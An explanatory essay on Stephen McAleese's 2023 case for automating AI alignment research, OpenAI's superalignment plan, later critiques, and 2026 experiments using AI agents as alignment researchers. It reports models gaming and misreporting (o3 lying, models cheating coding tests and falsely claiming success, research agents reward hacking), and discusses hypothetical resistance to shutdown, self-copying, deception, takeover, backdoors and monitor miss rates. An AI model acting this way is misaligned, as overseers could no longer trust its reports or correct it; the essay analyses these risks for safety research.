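# Stephen McAleese's 2023 case for automating AI alignment research

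## The 2023 post and the OpenAI plan it examined

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment researchers design training methods, test how trained models behave, and look inside the models for signs that something has gone wrong. Many work on problems that existing systems do not yet pose but that future ones might. These future systems include artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Capabilities research, a far larger effort, tries to make AI systems more able rather than safer.

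On 10 August 2023, Stephen McAleese posted *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023) on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment. In the essay, he asked whether AI systems could do the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. McAleese is a software engineer from Dublin who has since helped write two yearly reviews of technical safety research. The essay was prompted by a podcast, Daniel Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), released on 27 July. At the time, Leike ran alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the interview, he explained the company's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little human help.

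### Training on human judgment

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. In 2023 developers' main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to a pretrained model 100 times its size. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

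The weak point of RLHF is the human judge, who will reward a flawed answer if they cannot spot the flaw. Training then favors whatever looks right to the judge. Leike and his co-authors gave the example of finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper, which is already hard for people, and they warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. With a superintelligent system, the judges would be unable to evaluate the work properly on nearly every task. There would also be too much of it to check. Leike told Filan to imagine millions of virtual researchers producing far more than any staff could read and correct in detail. McAleese added that RLHF is open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

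OpenAI's answer was scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. In the simplest version, a model writes critiques of the work for a human reviewer. The reviewer may well miss a subtle bug in a program written by a model, but if a critique points to the faulty line, the reviewer only has to confirm that the fault is real. OpenAI had tried this on a summarization task, where model-written critiques increased the number of flaws people found by 50% on average.

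In recursive reward modeling, people first train an assistant to help with evaluation, then use it to supervise a new system on a harder task. That system can then help them evaluate the next one, and so on. This depends on checking work being easier than producing it, as when a reader recognizes a good paper they could not have written. Leike believed that checking is easier in alignment research too.

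Filan raised the concern that the first assistant might learn to write critiques that merely sound good. People would then use those critiques to train the next assistant, and the error would carry through every round. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and thought that experiments could measure the problem. Researchers can plant a flaw in a piece of work and measure how often a model mentions it when asked for a critique. They then train a version of the same model only to tell sound work from flawed work, and measure how often that version catches the flaw. A large difference between the two rates would mean that the model can detect problems its critiques leave out. McAleese thought recursive reward modeling improved on RLHF but would probably also fail at some level of capability.

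### From three pillars to superalignment

McAleese started from OpenAI's 2022 plan, which had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. McAleese concentrated on the third because it was the newest and most speculative. Leike, Schulman and Wu had argued for it on practical grounds. Nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. So they proposed the more modest goal of building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and leaving the rest of the search to it.

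OpenAI had reasons to think an AI system for alignment research would be manageable. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant domains, and OpenAI expected a narrow system to be easier to align than a general one. Language models already contained a lot of information about human values from their training text. They were not, by default, agents with their own goals, and they could do research without unrestricted internet access. But OpenAI also acknowledged a limitation that undercuts all these reasons. The least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it has been properly aligned, in which case AI would not help much. McAleese's whole assessment depends on how likely that is.

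Less than a year later the company raised its target from AGI to superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI set out three things it would have to do to align the first such researcher:

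1. Develop a scalable training method. This meant scalable oversight, plus research on generalization, which here means how a model trained on tasks people can supervise behaves on tasks they cannot.
2. Validate the resulting model, by automating the search for bad behavior and for suspicious structures inside the network. The study of those internal structures is called interpretability.
3. Stress test the whole pipeline, by training misaligned models on purpose and checking that the team's techniques catch them.

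Leike told Filan that validation would require the team to distinguish a system that is trying to help from one that looks the same from outside but is pretending to help while pursuing something else. Training on a test may simply teach a model to pass it, so he wanted some tests kept out of training altogether as an independent signal. Validation, the second step, consists of robustness and interpretability, two subjects in which OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had underinvested.

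Leike had harmless goals in mind for the stress tests. The team might train a model to get a person to say a certain catchphrase, or to run a computer command that does nothing, and to hide that it was trying. If the team's techniques failed to expose the model, the team would learn how weak those techniques were without doing real harm. He compared it to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting inside and shaking your hand.

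OpenAI gave itself four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment", which put the deadline in mid-2027. Leike roughly planned to know after two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it after three. That left about a year for it to work on superintelligence. The company would count a solution only if the evidence convinced the machine learning and safety community.

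OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over the four years. Leike said "secured to date" meant everything the company already had plus everything it had on order, and he thought the pledge might exceed all other investments in alignment combined. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received the promised computing power.

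### What the automated researcher would do

Leike expected the team to hand over one type of task at a time to AI, rather than have AI replace one employee after another, as the phrase "human-level" suggests. His reason was that AI systems have uneven skills. The models of 2023 knew more facts than any person but were bad at arithmetic. As AI took over each type of task across the whole team, the human researchers would move to whatever remained. He thought they would have to hand over 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks to get a really large increase in output.

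Leike divided alignment research tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as implementing an experiment, running it and looking at the results. He expected the industry to automate this work with or without his team, because anyone trying to make AI more capable needs it too. The second is deciding what to investigate, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight, how to make progress in interpretability, and what to do after finishing a paper. He saw automating this second kind of work as his team's job. It is also the harder kind to train AI to do, because experts disagree about which research directions are promising. Leike acknowledged this disagreement and took it as a sign that the field was immature and the problem hard.

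Leike did not think a system would need long-term goals of its own, which would make it more dangerous, to decide what to investigate. Each task could be small and self-contained, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiments, and a program could chain many such tasks together. Filan was doubtful, because choosing a good next experiment seems to require a view of the whole project. Leike replied that developers could state the larger aim in the instructions and have people judge each suggestion as it came, without waiting years to see how the research turned out. This training might well produce a less capable researcher than training on final results. He was willing to accept this because an internal research tool, unlike a commercial chatbot, does not have to beat competitors.

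How safe the arrangement is depends on which skills models develop first. Leike proposed measuring how good a model is at deceiving people, or at copying itself off the company's computers, and comparing that with how much it helps the research. A model that is very useful and bad at both would be reassuring. He called the order in which the skills appear an empirical question, and in 2023 he had little evidence about it. His team had tried repeatedly to use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

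### Why not hire more people?

McAleese gave two reasons for wanting an automated alignment researcher. The alignment problem may be too difficult for human researchers to solve, or they may need more time than they have before someone builds superintelligence. Leike's reason was that hiring more humans "doesn't scale that well", as he told Filan, whereas a lab can get more automated researchers by buying more processors. His team had about 20 people, and he expected it to have perhaps 30 by the end of 2023 and probably never more than a hundred.

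The whole field was also small. In a separate post in September 2022, McAleese counted about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy, or 400 in all. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, gave the same total in January 2023 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. McAleese repeated his count in September 2025 and found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, or 1,100 in all. That fits with 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

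These figures are rough because McAleese estimated many of them himself. He also counted only staff at organizations he could identify as working on safety, so he missed academics who do similar work under another label. His 2025 data show more researchers in earlier years than his 2022 data did, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. Still, the trend can be compared with OpenAI's timetable. He estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year, which would roughly double it in four years, while Leike hoped to multiply research output by ten, a hundred or a thousand.

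Leike also argued that because far fewer people work on making AI safe than on making it capable, safety research would gain more if automation helped both groups equally. McAleese was less comfortable with equal acceleration. If the time needed to solve alignment and the time needed to reach AGI both shrank from ten years to one, he expected the net effect to be harmful because governments and regulators would fall behind. He thought the benefit depended on speeding up alignment research more than capabilities research, and suggested that an alignment team might have to keep its automated researcher away from colleagues who would use it for capabilities work.

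### McAleese's verdict

McAleese did not think the automated researcher was the best option. Ideally, he would have preferred to enhance human intelligence or run detailed computer emulations of human researchers' brains, since humans already have human values, but he expected AGI to arrive long before either became possible. He thought the least risky and most feasible course was perhaps to keep adding human researchers, which would be enough if alignment turned out to be fairly easy and AGI fairly distant. He also considered slowing AI development down, but thought commercial pressure and the difficulty of coordination would make this hard. He saw the automated researcher as the option for the remaining case, in which the problem is too hard for people to solve in time and no one can give them more time.

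McAleese at first found the idea of automating alignment research unpromising, because it seems to require solving alignment in order to build the machine that solves alignment. He came to think that bootstrapping, in which a weak and roughly aligned AI helps to align a slightly stronger one, could avoid this problem, though with many risks. He was mainly uncertain about how capable the system must be to do useful research, and how much easier it is to align than a full AGI or a superintelligence. He ended up less optimistic than OpenAI and more optimistic than many alignment researchers, and was glad that the company was trying. For a probability of success, he deferred to the prediction market Manifold, where traders gave the superalignment team a 14% chance of solving alignment within its four years. Leike had told Filan that the plan was likely to succeed, so he and McAleese disagreed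 more than McAleese's mild wording suggests. But the traders were estimating the chance of a complete solution, by one team, on a fixed schedule. An automated researcher could fall well short of that and still be useful, and McAleese thought that GPT-4 with some extra training could already speed up alignment research to a limited extent.

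## Arguments from theory: could an AI be trusted to do alignment research?

McAleese's first doubt about an automated alignment researcher was that developers would have to solve alignment to build it. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, and in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* he pointed out that engineers often solve such problems. One example is the compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers sometimes write a compiler in the language it translates, so it would have to compile itself before it could run. They solve this by writing a first version in another language and using it to compile the next version, which can then compile its successors.

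Bootstrapping an alignment researcher would similarly start with a weak system, roughly as capable as GPT-4, that developers align with RLHF or recursive reward modeling. Each system would then help them find the alignment method for the next. People would do most of the research in the early rounds and gradually move into supervision. The compiler example shows that this kind of circular dependency can be resolved, but a programmer can run a compiler and see whether its output is right, while developers have no equally direct way to check whether a system is aligned.

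McAleese's argument works only if aligning an automated researcher is easier than aligning a superintelligence. Otherwise developers would exchange one hard problem for another and have two systems to align instead of one. He gave several reasons to think the researcher would be easier. Speeding up alignment research is a narrower goal than maximizing human happiness, so developers could specify it more simply and judge the results more easily. The researcher would have to satisfy one person or a small team, while a superintelligence in charge of the world would have to satisfy all of humanity. Developers could also keep the system at human level and run many copies of it, which might be much safer than building something smarter. His main doubt was that solving alignment might involve hard philosophical problems and knowledge from many fields, in which case the goal might be no easier to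 specify than happiness.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more general argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He considered an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argued that building this AI researcher cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who could work out how to build the superintelligence could also work out how to build the researcher. This seems right, but the two could still be about equally hard, which is McAleese's worst case. Carlsmith thought the AI researcher would be much easier to build, but acknowledged that others could dispute this.

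### McAleese's two cruxes

McAleese thought most disagreement about the plan came down to two questions, one of which is how capable an AI must be to do useful alignment research. OpenAI hoped that a fairly narrow system would be enough. McAleese suspected that the work is "AGI-complete", meaning that only an AI with general human-level ability could do it, because it draws on philosophy, mathematics, economics and machine learning. He guessed that weaker systems might double researchers' productivity but not do much more. He was not certain, because many AI researchers once wrongly thought that chess required general intelligence, and some parts of alignment research, such as generating proofs, may not require it either.

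The other question is how much harder alignment becomes as AI becomes more capable. McAleese plotted the two quantities, and in a reply to a commenter he said the disagreement was about the slope of the line. If the slope is gentle, a method that works on one system will need only modest changes for the next, and bootstrapping has a good chance. If it is steep, problems such as deception and self-preservation will appear faster than the researcher can find remedies, and developers can keep up only by limiting capabilities. Experiments on weak systems cannot settle this, since the line may get steeper later. Leike, who has seen several more generations of models since 2023, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had worried him, though, such as OpenAI's o3, which lied a lot, and Anthropic's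 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often cheated on coding tests.

Most of the risks McAleese lists arise because an AI researcher may have to be highly capable. It might pursue a distorted version of its goal, or learn to produce work that impresses evaluators without being any good. It might resist being shut down, copy itself to other computers, or improve itself until nobody could control it, because each of these could help it finish its research. In the worst case, it would take over the world's resources to work on alignment and cause human extinction as a side effect. Deception would also undermine bootstrapping, because developers need accurate measurements of each system before they build the next. McAleese expected bootstrapping to work below human level but was much less sure it would work above that level.

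These risks explain why he would have preferred enhanced humans or brain emulations if there were time for them. But emulations also have problems, which he drew from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Research on them could speed up AI as a side effect, and humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of advanced AI. McAleese also mentioned "cyborgism", in which people use language models to extend their own thinking and keep control of the research. This avoids most of the danger but probably loses most of the speed gained from automation.

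### What would be left to solve?

An AI that was good at alignment research would have to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Filan asked Leike what problems would be left for such a system to solve, given what OpenAI would already have solved to build it. Leike was not sure he understood the question and returned to his case for small, well-scoped tasks instead of long-run goals. Filan saw a tension between this and the aim of automating 99.9% of the work, because figuring out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty.

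Small tasks may make the automated researcher safer, but that doesn't explain what it would be for. When Filan asked again, Leike said that a method for aligning the researcher has to work only on alignment research, while a method for superintelligence has to work on every kind of task, for a system that thinks much faster and runs on a much larger scale. People would also want far more confidence in a superintelligence's alignment than a set of experiments can give. Leike hoped for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, or for a training method with theoretical guarantees, but he admitted that he did not know what either would look like. The first automated researchers would work on aligning their own successors instead of on those problems.

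This answers Filan's question, because there would be more to solve. But it does not show that the AI's part is larger than the part people would have to solve first. If an AI becomes useful for this work only once it is capable enough to be dangerous, people have to get through the most dangerous step without its help.

### Many copies of a safe system

A commenter on McAleese's post objected to his suggestion of running many human-level copies. The commenter linked to an essay by Mikhail Samin on the hard parts of alignment, and so was probably Samin himself. He accepted that a company could safely run one human-level researcher at human speed without understanding how it works. But he argued that thousands of fast copies would form a larger system, and that you can't infer what goals this system might pursue from the fact that each copy is harmless.

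McAleese replied that extra copies do more work but not much better work. He pointed out that OpenAI did not make GPT-4 by running many copies of GPT-3 together, and that corporations achieve more than individuals without being superintelligent. He considered GPT-4 more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3. The commenter answered that in computer security, one human-level system might find a serious unknown vulnerability every couple of months, while thousands of faster ones could find thousands and break into almost everything.

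The commenter is right that quantity can be dangerous even if quality stays the same, and the plan requires an enormous quantity of work, since Leike wanted thousands of years' worth every week. But the commenter gave no mechanism for the separate claim that the group of AIs as a whole would develop bad goals of its own, and another reader asked why a cluster of human-level minds would start cooperating in the first place. The objection therefore shows that developers need to test the whole group of agents as well as each model, but it does not establish how often such a group would go wrong.

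### Is checking research easier than doing it?

Most of these replies assume that people can tell good alignment research from bad. Leike defended that assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. For example, people can see who is winning a game they couldn't play well themselves and compare smartphones they couldn't build. His most relevant example was NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that tested how consistently its reviewers judged papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review. Separate committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

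That number is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since reviewers with the same training can make the same mistake.

Leike also argued, more convincingly, that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human research would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince others that it worked. Carlsmith's essay contains a partial answer. When people judge a colleague's work, they usually also have reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may lack that evidence about an AI. Carlsmith compared this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't make up such a good one. A superintelligence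 could, so the same alibi from it would be very weak evidence.

Leike recognized exceptions to the principle. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog and very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. A malicious AI could plant a hidden backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of that trick would approve the code. If a program might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. So his case is fairly good when people can test the work and the system is trying to help, but much weaker when either condition is missing.

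### Wrong answers without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that even a system with no hidden aims could mislead its developers. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they sketch, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. The researchers worry that an estimate could be low and convincing but wrong.

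They expect such errors to come from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Fuzzy tasks have no clear test of success, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, it is difficult to specify exactly what makes an image a picture of a bus, but people can easily tell whether it is one. In a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgment is also systematically flawed, so adding more judges with the same blind spots does not fix the problem.

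Alignment has many such tasks because researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Instead they test its honesty, look for suspicious patterns inside it, or experiment on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real case. Other sciences have similar problems, but later experiments usually expose the mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", and gave the idea up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. In alignment, researchers could discover a mistake by deploying a misaligned AI.

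Bowkis and colleagues acknowledged that human researchers make these errors too, but argued that an AI's errors would be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent could name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later, the research might rely on concepts people cannot follow at all.

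The evidence for this part of the argument is still limited. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that capable models often produce misleading work when a task is too hard. But developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues agreed that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. To show that AI research is worse than human research in the way they fear, someone would have to measure how many errors in each get past reviewers.

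Their point about correlated evidence does not depend on such a measurement. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault in a model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten share a flaw that hides the fault, such as assuming that the model cannot tell when it is being tested. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, and a thousand more tests with the same flaw would not bring it below 5%.

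The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any shared flaw. Shared flaws are a particular problem for an automated researcher, whose main advantage is the amount of work it can produce. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their biases, and the people who review their work also share biases. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but then they would have to trust its choice. Scalable oversight does not yet solve this either. It breaks a difficult question into easier ones, but existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain for the same reason. Nobody knows how large the shared risk is in practice. If it is 0.01% rather than 5%, the argument still holds but matters much less.

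Bowkis and colleagues suggested ways to study the problem. Researchers could have non-experts supervise an AI on questions that experts can grade, or ask agents to reproduce research finished after the agents' training data ends. They could also have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

### Which research to automate first

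Carlsmith shares much of this concern about evaluation but is more optimistic, because he thinks only some alignment research is so hard to judge. He divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In the easiest kind, they check whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments or mathematical proof. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

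Much alignment research is normal science. Researchers can experiment on AI models quickly and see everything inside them, which biologists and neuroscientists cannot do with their subjects. Carlsmith therefore wanted developers to first automate the work they can check by experiment or formal proof, and then use a great deal of that automated work to learn how to automate conceptual work. Automated researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which forms of AI assistance help people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to learn how it might behave on problems that nobody can check.

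Carlsmith did not think this was circular, since engineers could presumably build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics themselves. He was cautiously optimistic that building the automated researcher would not require major conceptual breakthroughs. However, he conceded that deciding whether it is safe would be partly a conceptual task, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment. Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors in that step. They also doubt that experimental work is as easy to check as it looks, because an agent testing a model has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret them. Carlsmith's approach becomes much harder if the AI is scheming, since it could hold back good research or behave differently on problems where people cannot check its work.

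In *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by the research organization Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divided alignment work differently. He defined empirical research as designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Anthropic's experiments, in which AI agents tried to raise a score chosen by people, are close to this. Conceptual research includes deciding what to aim for and designing the tests and metrics to measure it, although designing these is often the hardest part of an empirical project. His third type, direct alignment work, is engineering that makes a particular system more aligned, for example by having AI check its training data or monitor it during training.

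Cotton-Barratt expected experiments to be automated first anyway, because automating them takes nearly the same skills as automating capabilities research, so he saw little reason to speed this up. He thought it more urgent to prepare good metrics for the agents to use. If the metrics are poor, many automated researchers could produce systems that score well but are less aligned than ones engineers had built using their best judgment. Some of the work that Carlsmith hoped to hand over early, such as inventing new tests of scalable oversight, would count as conceptual under this division and so be harder to automate.

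Cotton-Barratt thought that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole problem, because the systems doing that research could then prepare the other two kinds of work. Direct alignment work could in principle also produce safe systems. But without better conceptual understanding, developers would struggle to be confident that they had succeeded, and their methods might stop working with any new generation of AI.

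## Controlled experiments with AI agents as researchers

Cotton-Barratt expected AI to take over running experiments before it could decide what the experiments should aim for. Three studies from 2026 broadly support him. All three used AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps by themselves, such as writing code, running it and deciding what to try next. In two studies from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people chose the score that the agents should improve, and the agents raised it a great deal. In a study led by researchers at Princeton University, agents had to judge for themselves what would make a good answer, and the experts who graded their work rejected it.

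### A weak teacher and a stronger student

OpenAI's superalignment team posed the problem of weak-to-strong supervision in 2023. Researchers can't yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so they substitute a small model for the people and a larger model for the superintelligence. The small model, called the teacher, labels the training data, with many mistakes. The researchers train the larger model, called the student, on only those labels and see how far it surpasses the teacher.

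They measure this as performance gap recovered (PGR). The gap runs from the teacher's own score up to a ceiling, which is the score the student reaches when researchers train it on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 on a test and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 64.6 has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the student reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

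In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. The teacher had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the student had four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each agent had its own workspace, a vague starting direction and working code for several existing methods. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, while a separate server scored their results.

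Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 an hour. In the invented example above, the agents' student would score 79.4.

The comparison favors the agents because the two researchers were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones, and the agents started from the researchers' code. The agents could also submit results as often as they liked, which let them practice on the test data.

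New tasks were a better test of the agents' methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports results for the best two. The top method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, with the code score still double the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues traced this failure to the method's reliance on the student's abilities before training, which were much weaker in code.

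Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls it one of the top methods and lists it with a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong, partly from the student's own initial preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had elicited the preferences poorly, since they had tried only one simple way of doing it. One failed attempt is little evidence about the agents' other methods, but it shows that success on small models may not carry over to large ones.

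Researchers can calculate PGR only when they have the correct answers. The agents used this score to choose between ideas, but nobody could compute it for a superintelligence's hardest work. Any method the agents discover has to be developed on problems people can check and then work on ones they can't, so the mixed results on new tasks are more informative than the score of 0.97. Anthropic acknowledged that it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hoped that better weak-to-strong methods could later help train agents to judge research that is harder to score.

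### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one problem to ten in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The problems included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of holding to the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to improve a small, openly available model. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and get back a score. It was not allowed to copy good behavior from a stronger model.

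A method's score is the share of the "safety gap" it closes, which is the difference between the original model's benchmark score and a perfect one. If a model starts at 60% on a benchmark and training raises it to 90%, the method has closed three quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean to penalize uneven progress. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closes 81% of the gap on one and 1% on the other gets 9%, while an ordinary average would give it 41%.

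Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then used a benchmark they had hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They helped in nearly every comparison on Petri, an automated audit in which another model generates scenarios to draw out bad behavior.

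These results depended on how people had set up the scoring. In one variation, agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2% on a related benchmark and did worse than the original model on another. In another variation, agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring submission got 48, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests, a problem they had thought to check for in advance. The best submission they accepted got 22.

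Near the top, a higher score was also a weak sign of a safer model. On Petri's deception score, where lower is safer, the winning method got 5.7, a middling method 5.4 and the untrained model 7.5. The researchers made this comparison for only two of the ten failures.

All ten winning methods also lowered the model's scores for following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's score on three tests of general ability, but the tests were small enough that a method could cause a ten-point drop without being disqualified. The first version of the paper said in places that the methods preserve general capability. A revised version has a more cautious title and says they "largely" preserve it.

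Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year of experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% across several runs.

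But the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not revise them. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the best of 150 noisy results is partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability tests scored above zero, and even one round of revision might have changed that. Chen and colleagues saw the results as an argument for dividing the work rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

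Their final trial is the closest anyone has come to the bootstrapping McAleese described. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

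That is an impressive result for so little data, but there are reasons for caution. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on a general capability index. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself. The researchers also did not check whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

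### Cheating by research agents

Some agents in both Anthropic studies engaged in reward hacking. None of the researchers in the weak-to-strong study had predicted their agents' tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers patched the system. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used reward hacking. In the study of ten failures, an AI monitor caught cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). The researchers did not report any method from those attempts as a winner.

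The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, because that figure includes only the cheating the monitor caught. The monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested AI monitors on 169 transcripts of research agents that contained cheating. The monitors had to find the exact commands involved, usually one among hundreds. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed commands and false alarms. This score doesn't measure how much Anthropic's monitor missed, because most of the cheating was artificial and finding every command is harder than noticing that a run looks suspicious.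 It does show that good monitors still miss some cheating when it is known to be there.

### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test AI agents on research that cannot be graded automatically. They found two teams whose NeurIPS submissions were not yet public, gave an agent the main question from each paper, and asked the teams to review what it wrote. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analyzing tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

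Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional money for computing. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

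The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly and settled for narrower claims. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. The agent studying tables discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

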